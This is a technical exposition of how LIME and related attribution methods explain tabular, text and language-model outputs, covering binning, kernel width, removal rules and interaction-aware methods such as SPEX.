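Because of these losses, LIME has to draw values at random. The vector (0, 1), for example, allows any age in three of the quarters and any income in one. Two altered rows with the same vector can therefore get different outputs from the model, and the surrogate can only treat the difference as noise.

### A rising model with a coefficient of zero

The merging of the other bins can hide a simple effect. Suppose a table has one column with three bins, and the model outputs 0.2 in the low bin, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 in the high bin. The input is in the middle bin. With a single on/off entry and an intercept, least squares gives the average output when the entry is on, minus the average when it is off:

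| Copies in the low and high bins | Average output when off | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| equal numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| 1 low for every 3 high | 0.65 | 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15 |
| 3 low for every 1 high | 0.35 | 0.50 − 0.35 = +0.15 |

The model's output rises steadily in all three cases. The coefficient measures whether the input's bin has a higher output than the mixture of the other bins, so it doesn't show which way the output would move if the value increased. Changing the kernel width would not change this, because every copy with the column off has the same weight.

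In the case with equal numbers, the surrogate's R² is zero, so the user would have reason to distrust the explanation. But in a table with many columns, the other columns could keep the R² high.

LIME's default of four bins makes a coefficient of exactly zero less likely. If the outputs in the four bins are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the coefficients are −0.40, −0.13, +0.13 and +0.40. Someone whose value falls in the second bin would still see a negative coefficient, even though higher values in that column raise the output.

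### How the counts enter the coefficients

Sokol and Flach derived the general result for two columns. Let $n$ be the number of copies, and let $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ be the numbers with both columns on, only the first on and only the second on. The least-squares errors must sum to zero over all copies, over the copies with the first column on, and over those with the second on. Dividing each sum by the number of copies in it gives

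$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_0+\tfrac{n_{11}+n_{10}}{n}\,\theta_1+\tfrac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{n}\,\theta_2&=\bar y\\
\theta_0+\theta_1+\tfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}}\,\theta_2&=\bar y_1\\
\theta_0+\tfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}}\,\theta_1+\theta_2&=\bar y_2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the intercept, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the coefficients, $\bar y$ is the model's average output over all copies, and $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are its averages over copies with the first and second column on, respectively. The model affects the intercept and coefficients only through these three averages. The rest depends on how many copies fall in each cell, which the sampling determines.

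With a single column, the first two equations reduce to $\theta_1=(\bar y_1-\bar y)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of copies with the column on. If four copies in the three-bin example fall in the middle bin, one in the low bin and three in the high bin, then $\bar y$ is 0.575, $p$ is 0.5, and the coefficient is again −0.15.

Sokol and Flach conclude that someone could manipulate an explanation by adding copies of data points to well-chosen cells. They divide 24 evenly spaced points into bins in two different ways, then add six points to one version. This makes the proportions in the formula equal, and if the model outputs only class labels, a fit without an intercept gives the same explanation for both versions.

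Copies that differ from the explained row in every column can change the coefficients of a surrogate that fits an intercept, as LIME's does. This contradicts their remark that such copies can affect only the intercept. In the three-bin example, the copies in the outer bins differ from the explained row in its only column, and changing their proportions alone moves the coefficient from 0 to −0.15.

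Quartile bins make this manipulation harder, because LIME draws from all four quarters equally often. But the user supplies the training data that sets the bin boundaries. Adding high earners to that data would raise the income boundaries and could move an applicant from the third quarter to the second.

### What LIME recovers from a linear model

A linear model is a good test because there is little dispute about its correct explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, began with a simplified LIME that used normally distributed data and weights based on the distance between the actual values. They used it to explain the model $10x_1-10x_2$ on a table with ten columns. The eight unused columns correctly got coefficients of about zero. The other two got 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second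 coefficient vanish, but not the first.

Their follow-up paper analysed the default software, without feature selection, and found that the kernel width has no effect on a linear model's coefficients. With many copies, the coefficient of column $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\Bigl(m_{\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq \text{own}}m_b\Bigr)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's slope for the column, $p$ is now the number of bins, and $m_b$ is the mean of the values drawn in bin $b$. "Own" is the bin that contains the explained row's value. The bracket is the three-bin calculation again, with column values in place of outputs.

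For example, suppose a column's values are evenly spread between −10 and 10, so their average is zero, and the model's slope for that column is 1. KernelSHAP with marginal removal gives the slope times the value's distance from that average.

| Value in the explained row | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.33 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 3.33 | 5 | 4.5 |
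| 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With four bins, 0.5 and 4.5 get the same coefficient because they are in the same bin, while −0.5 and 0.5 get opposite coefficients because a boundary separates them. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two rows in the same bin for every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The explanation is therefore stable inside a bin but can jump at its edge. They suggest these jumps may account for some of the instability other researchers had observed.

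With five bins, values near the centre get no credit. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten columns and an input near the centre. Going from four bins to five moved every coefficient in the explanation close to zero.

Even with the default four bins, a skewed column can get a coefficient of zero whatever its slope. For example, mean incomes in the four quarters might be 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000. For someone in the third quarter, the other three means also average 40,000, so income gets a coefficient of zero. KernelSHAP would also give zero to an income of exactly 40,000, the overall average, but not to every income in that quarter.

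The follow-up also contains two results that favor LIME. A column that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model is not linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of its columns, each column's coefficient depends only on that column's function. Both results hold because LIME samples the columns independently, which is also why it produces impossible combinations of values when columns are correlated.

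### The kernel width in other models

For nonlinear models, the kernel width can matter a great deal. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a smooth model of wine quality, one coefficient changed sign. They recommend large widths, at which the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default for tabular data satisfactory. With a very large width, a column's coefficient is the average output when its value falls in the same bin as the explained example, minus the average when it falls in any other bin, so the surrogate is hardly local.

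They also state that every coefficient tends to zero as the width tends to zero. This can't be right for plain least squares, since their formula for linear models does not contain the width. The zeros in their experiment probably come from the software's ridge penalty, which dominates the fit once nearly all the copies have negligible weight.

### Effects that the rest of the table hides

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) focus mainly on locality in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. A surrogate fitted to samples from the whole dataset can miss an effect that matters only near the explained row.

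Suppose a credit model has ten columns. It adds 0.40 to the risk if savings and income are both in their lowest quarter, and savings have no other effect. For an applicant in both lowest quarters, moving savings to another quarter lowers the risk by 0.40. But most of LIME's copies have a higher income, so savings make no difference in them. With the default width, savings get a coefficient of only 0.11. If another column changes everyone's risk by 0.15, LIME ranks it above savings, although savings affect this applicant's risk far more.

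LIME draws too few copies near the row for a narrower kernel to fix this in practice, although in principle the coefficient approaches 0.40 as the width shrinks. A typical copy matches the applicant's quarters in only two or three of the ten columns, and only about one copy in 35,000 differs in exactly one column. The default sample of 5,000 copies will usually contain none of these close copies for a narrower kernel to weight more heavily.

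Laugel and colleagues propose drawing samples around a relevant part of the model's decision boundary instead of around the row. This suits someone who wants to know what separates a refusal from an approval. It is less suitable for a regression model, which has no such boundary. If the row is far from the boundary, the surrogate may give little information about the model's behaviour at the row itself.

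LIME can also give a column credit because of distant cells, even when the model is flat around the row. Suppose a two-column model outputs 1 when the first column is in its third quarter and the second is in its fourth, and 0 everywhere else. For a row with the first column in its third quarter and the second in its first, the output is 0 there and in all neighbouring cells. With default settings, LIME gives the first column 0.23 and the second −0.11. The first gets credit because some copies keep it in its third quarter while the second lands in its fourth, and the model outputs 1 for those copies.

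Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts in explanations of decision trees and of models built from Gaussian bumps. They expect the artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, where cells line up less often, and suggest basing the weights partly on actual distances between values. Bins are only part of the cause. KernelSHAP would also give the first column some credit, about 0.09, because it too averages over distant rows.

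### Categories and one-hot columns

A categorical column such as region needs no bins, and its on/off entry records whether the category matches the explained row's. LIME's documentation says it draws replacement categories in proportion to their frequency in the training data, so the arithmetic of the three-bin example applies here too. Suppose the model outputs 0.2 for the south, 0.5 for the north and 0.8 for the east. For an applicant from the north, the coefficient is 0 if the south and east are equally common in the training data, and −0.15 if the east is three times as common. Two branches of a bank could use the same model and get different explanations for the same applicant only because each gives LIME its own customers as training data.

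Rare categories also make the estimate noisier. If 1% of the training rows have the applicant's category, only about 50 of 5,000 copies will have the feature on. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.03, compared with less than 0.01 for a quartile bin of a numerical column.

Many models receive a category as one-hot columns, with a separate 0/1 column for each value, and exactly one of these columns is 1 in a real row. If there are four equally common regions and the explainer draws each column separately, only 42% of the altered rows have exactly one region. Another 32% have none, and 26% have two or more. The explanation may then list "south = 0" and "east = 0" as separate reasons, although both follow from the applicant living in the north.

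As with principal components, the remedy is to alter the original column and treat the conversion as part of the black box. The user also has to tell LIME that the column is categorical. Otherwise, if the regions are stored as the numbers 1 to 4, LIME treats them as quantities and produces features such as "region ≤ 2".

### Scales and engineered columns

A distance computed from the columns' actual values depends on their units. Suppose one copy differs from an applicant by 1,000 euros of income and another by ten years of age. In raw units their distances are 1,000 and 10, so the kernel treats the first copy as much further away. If the standard deviations are 20,000 euros and 15 years, the standardised distances are 0.05 and 0.67, so the second copy is further away. Standardising is better, but it still assumes that one standard deviation of income matters as much as one of age.

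By default, LIME counts how many columns have moved to a different quarter, so units don't matter. But this means small and large changes count the same, as with copies B and C.

Many engineered columns are transformations of a single original column, such as the logarithm of income. Quartile bins handle these well. The logarithm preserves the order of the values, so an applicant in the third quarter of income is also in the third quarter of log income, and the explanation can show the range in euros. Only the values drawn within each quarter differ, which can shift the coefficient slightly.

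Bins work less well when several engineered columns come from one original. A table may contain income and income squared, or a filled-in value and a flag for missing data. LIME samples these columns separately, so it can combine a low income with a high squared income. The same remedy works here. Whether a ratio of two columns should appear as a separate feature depends on what the reader needs to know.

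### Bins that follow the model

Quartile boundaries depend only on the data and can miss the places where the model's output changes. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 0.8 to applicants under 25 and 0.3 to everyone else, and the lowest quarter of ages ends at 30. If two-fifths of the values that LIME draws in this quarter are under 25, the average output there is 0.50, compared with 0.30 in the other quarters. LIME then gives "age ≤ 30" a coefficient of +0.20 for both a 22-year-old and a 28-year-old. This is misleading for the 28-year-old, because the model gives that applicant the same risk as someone aged 60.

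The software also uses the same boundaries for every row it explains. Sokol and Flach compare this to dividing one image into superpixels and using those outlines on unrelated images.

They recommend decision trees instead, which place their boundaries where the outputs change. To compare trees with quartile bins, they measured how much the labels varied within each cell. For classification they used the Gini impurity, and for regression the mean squared error:

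$$\text{Gini}=\sum_c p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}(y_i-\bar y_H)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the cell $H$, $|H|$ is the number of rows in the cell, and $\bar y_H$ is their average label. The overall score is the average over cells, weighted by number of rows. Lower scores are better. Sokol and Flach calculated the score for whole datasets and for the neighbourhoods of individual rows. A row's neighbourhood contained the rows whose distance from it was within 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

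The datasets covered wine, breast cancer, house prices and diabetes. On all four, trees matched the quartile bins with fewer cells. For the two regression datasets, the paper gives the number of leaves, or final cells, that a tree needed to beat the quartile bins:

| Data | Quartile cells in use, whole dataset | Tree leaves needed | Quartile cells in use, neighbourhoods (maximum) | Tree leaves needed |
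|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 441 | 80 | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 428 | 224 | 245 | 112 |

These counts are for the quartile cells before LIME merges them into on/off vectors, which loses more detail. An earlier version of Sokol and Flach's study used neighbourhoods with twice the radius, and its results also favoured trees.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks, partly because training a tree directly reduces the score used in the test. The datasets are also small. The house-price data have 506 rows and the diabetes data 442, so most of the occupied quartile cells contain a single row and have no error wherever their boundaries lie. The tree with 224 leaves has about two patients per leaf, and nobody would read it as an explanation.

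Sokol and Flach used the datasets' true labels in place of a black-box model's outputs, and they say this does not affect the validity of the results. This seems acceptable for showing that boundaries that take account of the labels can separate them with fewer cells. But the experiment doesn't show how well either method would reproduce a particular model's outputs, which may be much smoother than the labels.

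### Other ways to explain a table

If a user switches binning off, the surrogate works with the column's values and estimates a slope, so it would correctly report a rise in the three-bin example. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result by Agarwal and colleagues that, without binning, LIME's explanations are close to those of methods that use the model's gradient.

A slope fails in other cases, however. If the outputs in four evenly spaced quarters are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, a straight line fitted to them is flat. For someone in the second quarter, the binned explanation gives −0.20, correctly showing that the output there is lower than the average across the other quarters. Switching binning off also doesn't solve the problem of locality unless the user draws samples near the row.

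More bins would bring the explanation closer to the exact value. But each bin would then contain fewer copies, and LIME would still merge all the other bins into one "off" state. Sokol and Flach see little benefit in more than three bins per column, since the boundaries on either side of the explained value matter most. An explanation could instead keep the bins below and above the value separate, which would take two numbers per column. In the three-bin example, these would show that a lower value reduces the output by 0.3 and a higher one raises it by 0.3, whereas the single coefficient is zero.

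A decision tree can also replace the linear surrogate. Its boundaries are set during fitting, and it can represent interactions, such as savings mattering only at low incomes. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) takes a similar approach with trees that are also neural networks. Ordinary trees need many steps to approximate a smooth slope or a comparison between two columns. They are also usually built one split at a time, so they can miss columns that matter only in combination.

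Finally, Sokol and Flach suggest drawing altered rows in the original columns and working out their on/off vectors afterwards. This avoids the random step from a vector back to a row, so they expect more stable explanations. Changing the order may not achieve much by itself. Garreau and von Luxburg note that, in the simplified setting of their first analysis, drawing values first and binning them later gives the same distribution as drawing bins first. The main advantage is probably that the user can choose where to sample, for example by drawing ages within five years of the applicant's. Someone then has to choose a neighbourhood size for every column, and each neighbourhood must extend beyond the applicant's bin, or that column's on/off entry will never change.

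## Text: words and tokens as features

A document already consists of units that readers know, so text needs no bins. LIME treats each distinct word as one feature, so when it removes "good" from a review that contains the word ten times, it removes all ten occurrences at once.

This works well when a model relies on single words that have nothing to do with the subject. The standard example is a newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues found that after the headers containing such words were removed, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which would not help with posts by new authors either.

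That classifier received single words without their order, so LIME's features were almost the same as its inputs. Newer models process words in context, so a list of separate words can leave out much of what they use.

### What LIME recovers from simple text models

Mardaoui and Garreau tested LIME on models whose workings are known. The models receive TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare in the collection. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the document and in $N_j$ of the collection's $N$ documents, its value is

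$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

They first show that an altered copy's weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing. If $s$ of $d$ distinct words are gone, the weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. A copy without "the" therefore counts as much as a copy without "not", although the second may mean the opposite of the original.

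One of their test models returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a very wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two words about 0.2 each, and all remaining words nearly zero. This seems a fair summary, since "food" alone is enough to make the model return 1, while the other two words must appear together.

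For a linear model that multiplies each TF-IDF value by a weight $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

A word with a weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 would get about 0.82, which is about 1.4 times the product of the two numbers. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting some words raises the values of the others. For example, if four words have values of 0.5 each, deleting two of them raises the remaining two to 0.71.

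Mardaoui and Garreau derive the value 1.36 for a very wide kernel and are surprised that it also fits the default width. The fit may be partly coincidence. If many words have similar TF-IDF values, replacing their approximation with an exact calculation gives about 1.6 for a very wide kernel and 1.3 for the default one.

Their theorem also says how many altered copies would guarantee stable coefficients. The number grows in proportion to

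$$d^9\,e^{10/\nu^2}$$

Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the bound by 512, and at the default width its second factor alone is more than $10^{69}$. The bound is far too high, because results from 5,000 copies matched the theory well in experiments with 29 and 35 distinct words, and it gives no useful guidance for a long document.

The analysis leaves out feature selection, so it describes the full set of coefficients and not the short list that a user normally sees.

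### "Not bad"

Suppose a model scores how positive a review is and predicts "positive" above 0.5. It gives the phrase *not bad* a score of 0.8. Counting all four on/off combinations equally, the best weighted sum gives "not" a coefficient of 0.3 and "bad" a coefficient of 0:

| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
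| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

"Bad" gets a weight of 0, although deleting it would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.4 and change the prediction. This is because "bad" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is missing, and the two effects cancel. The Shapley values for "not" and "bad" are also 0.3 and 0, for the same reason.

How far the effects cancel depends on how often the most heavily weighted copies contain "not". With a very narrow kernel, nearly all of them do, and "bad" gets a coefficient of +0.4. If most of the weight went to copies without "not", its coefficient would be negative. This may be why the coefficient of "came" changed sign with the kernel width in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment.

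The surrogate's R² is only 0.36. The missing part is the interaction, which is how far the joint effect of the two words differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$0.8-0.1-0.4+0.5=0.8$$

A surrogate with a term for the pair reproduces all four scores exactly:

$$g=0.5-0.1\cdot\text{not}-0.4\cdot\text{bad}+0.8\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{bad}$$

Each word alone counts against the film, but together they count strongly in its favour. Most readers would find this closer to what the phrase means.

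Treating "not bad" as one feature is simpler. It gets 0.3, the difference between the model's output with both words and with neither. But someone has to know in advance which words belong together, and trying every combination takes a lot of computation. A review with 256 words has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which a reader could easily take to mean that the model treats "fails" as praise.

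### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

So far, a word that is off has simply disappeared. An explainer can also put a mask token in its place, which is a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, or it can insert another word. Suppose a model gives the phrase *great service* a score of 0.90:

| What happens to "great" | Score afterwards | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| deleted | 0.60 | 0.30 |
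| replaced with a mask token | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| replaced with a likely word, "good" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| replaced with an opposite, "awful" | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The third row is a form of conditional removal, because the new word fits the remaining words. It measures what "great" adds beyond what a reader would have guessed from those words. The fourth row measures how much worse the score would be if the reviewer had said the opposite.

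Lopardo and colleagues chose the fourth option for FRED. It replaces a word with a random one of the same part of speech and, if the word is positive or negative, of the opposite sentiment. They argue that replacing "great" with "amazing" would probably change little and so hide the word's influence. This approach is reasonable for reviews, but it needs a collection of suitable words, and many words have no obvious opposite, so FRED also offers masking.

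Deleting words can produce texts no person would write, and models may respond to them in strange ways. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It still gave the right answer after the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

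They applied this to three tasks, with these average results:

| Task | Words left | People's accuracy on the full text | People's accuracy on the reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (cases where it does) | 1.5 | 76% | 28% |

The figures in the first row are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers. The models' accuracy did not fall, because the procedure kept every prediction the same. People also had little preference between the reduced texts and texts with random words removed.

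The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won free advertising, deleting the single word with the lowest importance score changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

However, some of these results are due more to the models than to deletion. When asked where the Broncos practised, the model gave the same answer after the word "Broncos" was removed. Feng and colleagues accept that an explanation which gives "Broncos" little weight would correctly describe a faulty model. The paragraph also stayed in place, so a model could have learned to pick a likely answer from it whatever the question was. The networks date from around 2017, and current language models may behave quite differently.

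Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared several removal rules directly. They trained two kinds of language network, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Their five rules were:

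- deleting the token
- replacing it with a mask token
- telling the network's attention mechanism to ignore it
- setting the numbers that represent it to zero
- averaging the predictions over replacements that a language model suggests

The mask token and the attention rule did best. With RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention rule on film reviews. With BERT, zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Suggested replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

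Hase and colleagues use accuracy to estimate how closely the altered text resembles the model's training data. This is only a rough guide, since a fluent replacement can lower accuracy by supporting the wrong label, even if the new sentence resembles the training data. The ranking may also not carry over to other networks. BERT and RoBERTa are trained to fill in masked words, so the mask token appears often in their training, whereas models such as Llama are trained to predict the next word and usually have no such token.

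They also argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. But a model has learned nothing about inputs unlike its data, so its outputs on them depend partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

Their example is a BERT model trained to judge single words. Masking the word leaves a single mask token, an input that never occurred in this training. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a score of 0.9, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.8. The attribution for "great" is then 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, even if the two models agree on every real word.

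This is a strong objection to reading the attribution as something the model learned. It is weaker if the reader wants to know what one particular model does, including what it does by accident. Hase and colleagues accept that for a single trained model there is no doubt about why the output changed, since only the removed feature differs.

Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. For each training text, they add a copy that keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts improved by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal rules almost vanished. Only the model's developer can do this, because an auditor who retrained the model would be explaining a different one.

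### Word order

When LIME deletes words, the others keep their order, but words that were apart can become adjacent. Deleting "bad but" from *the food was not bad but good* leaves *the food was not good*. The explanation then credits "bad" and "but" with separating "not" from "good". Replacing the deleted words with a mask token partly avoids this, because the token marks the gap between the two words.

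Removing words cannot show the effect of their order. *The dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog* have the same words and therefore the same features. A model may treat the two sentences very differently, but every altered copy of the first keeps the remaining words in their original order. Adding interactions does not help, because they are estimated from the same copies. To measure the effect of order, an explainer would need a feature whose "off" state is a rearranged sentence.

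### Repeated and redundant words

Treating all occurrences of a word as one feature suits a model that only counts words, but it can combine different uses of the word when the model uses context. In *not bad, but not cheap*, LIME deletes both occurrences of "not" together. If the first raises the score by 0.5, the second lowers it by 0.3, and the effects are additive, the word gets a weight of 0.2, which matches neither effect.

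FRED avoids this by treating each position as a separate feature, but that can hide a word that matters. If a spam filter flags any message with at least one "free" and a message contains two, deleting either one doesn't change the result, so a user who deletes one position at a time would conclude that "free" is irrelevant.

Synonyms cause the same problem, and grouping identical words does not solve it. Suppose a model gives a review 0.9 if it contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither:

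| Method | Superb | Excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the full review | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 |

As the first row shows, each word is unnecessary while the other is present. But deleting both lowers the score by 0.4, so the words still matter. LIME's result again depends on the kernel width, moving towards zero as the kernel gets narrower.

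The interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5, or −0.4. Kang and colleagues read negative interactions like this as a sign of redundancy, because the two words together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The reader needs this number to tell whether two words are redundant or each has a small effect of its own. Ten synonyms would get only 0.04 each, so a less important word could outrank them all, as savings outranked the two salary columns.

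### Tokens smaller than words

Language models usually divide text into tokens, which can be shorter than words. A tokenizer, the program that does this, might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". If the explainer removes tokens one at a time, deleting the first leaves "believable" and deleting the second leaves "unable", a word with a different meaning. The attribution for "believ" would then depend partly on the model's output for "unable".

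The sum of the attributions for a word's tokens need not equal the effect of removing the whole word, because the separate scores also depend on how the model responds to fragments of the word. Switching all of a word's tokens on and off together is safer. It also makes explanations of two models easier to compare, since models often split the same word differently.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) also consider tokens often too fine. Their method, MExGen, uses a separate language-processing program to divide text into sentences, phrases and words. PartitionSHAP, the default for text in the SHAP software, instead starts from tokens, groups them into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score.

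### A score for a written answer

A classifier returns a number, and every method so far has explained that number. A large language model returns text, so the user first has to turn the text into a score. If the user can see the model's probabilities, a natural choice is how likely the model would still be to write its original answer:

$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\bigr)$$

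Here $x$ is the altered prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens.

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Deleting a word from the prompt lowers the first probability to 0.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The mean log probability falls from −0.16 to −0.86, so the word gets an attribution of about 0.69.

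In an answer of 50 tokens, the same change to one token would contribute only 0.03. A single token may contain the fact the reader cares about, such as a date or a drug's name. An instruction that slightly affects the style of every token could then rank above the part of the prompt that supplied the fact. Explaining only the important part of the answer would help, but someone has to choose that part.

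Companies that sell access to a model often return only the text it generates. The explainer then has to get a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the TF-IDF values of the words in the two answers. This can be misleading. If all words count equally, "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" have a similarity of 0.75, while "the answer is 12" and "it comes to twelve" have a similarity of zero. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

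Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several scores, including ones that use another language model to judge similarity of meaning. Explanations based on the model's own probabilities clearly differed from the rest and performed well whichever score was used to evaluate them. When the probabilities are not available, the closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT's internal representations of their words.

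In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company thought that explanations based on BERTScore described the model better than those based on its probabilities. Their opinion is not strong evidence that this is true, because they saw a text, its summary and some highlighted passages, but could not check what the model had used.

### Long prompts and larger units

A prompt can contain thousands of words, and each altered copy requires another run of an expensive model. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. One of its variants, C-LIME, limits the number of copies per unit, for example to ten, and switches off only a few units at a time, which keeps the copies closer to the original than LIME's are.

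Suppose a prompt has 30 sentences of 20 words each, and scoring takes 10 runs per unit. Scoring the sentences takes 300 runs. Splitting one sentence into words gives 49 units (20 words and 29 sentences), which take another 490 runs. Scoring all 600 words would take 6,000 runs.

The saving depends on the first step finding the right sentence. If two sentences both state the answer, deleting just one may not change the output, so both could get low scores and the method would not go on to score their words. A sentence may also matter only in combination with a distant one. MExGen's Shapley variant is likely to miss this because it varies only units close to the one it is scoring.

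Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by deleting the highest-ranked parts of a text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output score changed. On news summaries by a small model, C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP 10.7, where higher is better. On questions about a paragraph, they scored 61.2 and 59.4, and leaving out one unit at a time scored 59.9. The benefit of a more complicated method therefore seems to vary a lot by task. Survey respondents showed no significant preference between explanations that stopped at sentences and those that continued to phrases.

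Researchers still use this approach. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each answer to a question about a paragraph, MExGen scores the paragraph's sentences first and then the words in the highest-scoring sentence.

The user must also decide which parts of the prompt stay fixed. MExGen can keep a template's words, such as "Context:", unchanged, and often the question too. This suits someone who wants to know which passage supported an answer. But a method that never alters the question cannot show that the model ignored it, as some of Feng and colleagues' models did.

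TokenSHAP uses smaller units and a simpler calculation. It always tests the prompt with each token removed in turn, and adds random combinations of tokens if the user's budget allows. It scores each token by taking the average similarity of the answers when the token is present and subtracting the average when it is missing, then rescales the scores.

Despite its name, this method doesn't use the Shapley formula, and it gives too little credit to words that matter only together. Suppose one word adds 0.4 to the similarity on its own, and three others add 0.6, but only if all three are present. The Shapley values are 0.4 for the first word and 0.2 for each of the others. The plain difference over all combinations is also 0.4 for the first word, but only 0.15 for each of the others.

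Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, TokenSHAP, by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted words. The difference was 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should give a difference of about zero, so a good part of TokenSHAP's apparent advantage may be noise. The test also assumes that the inserted words did not affect the answer, which may be wrong for some prompts.

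### Finding interactions in long texts

SPEX looks for groups of words or sentences that matter together, and its inventors report that it can handle about 1,000 units. It writes the model's score as

$$f(m)=\sum_k(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here $m$ records which units are present, $k$ marks a group of units, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of units in the group that are present. $F(k)$ measures how much the group matters. For "not bad", $F$ is −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. The square of each value is the amount of variation that group explains. The single words account for 0.0225 of the total 0.0625, or 36%, which is the share the linear surrogate reproduced. The pair accounts for the other 64%.

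A text with 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible groups, so SPEX relies on nearly all of them having an $F$ close to zero. The altered copies are designed so that the groups fall into bins, most of which contain at most one important group. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain units switched the other way. The resulting pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a damaged message. If many groups matter, more of them share bins and the method can fail.

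Kang and colleagues report that, on long inputs, SPEX reproduced model outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score units separately. They measured this on texts with units hidden at random, so about half of each text was usually missing. The result may not show how well SPEX describes small changes to the original prompt.

Kang and colleagues show what interactions can add, using a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP rated the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words, while SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction shows only which words mattered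 together. Rewriting the puzzle without its usual vocabulary would test the explanation better.

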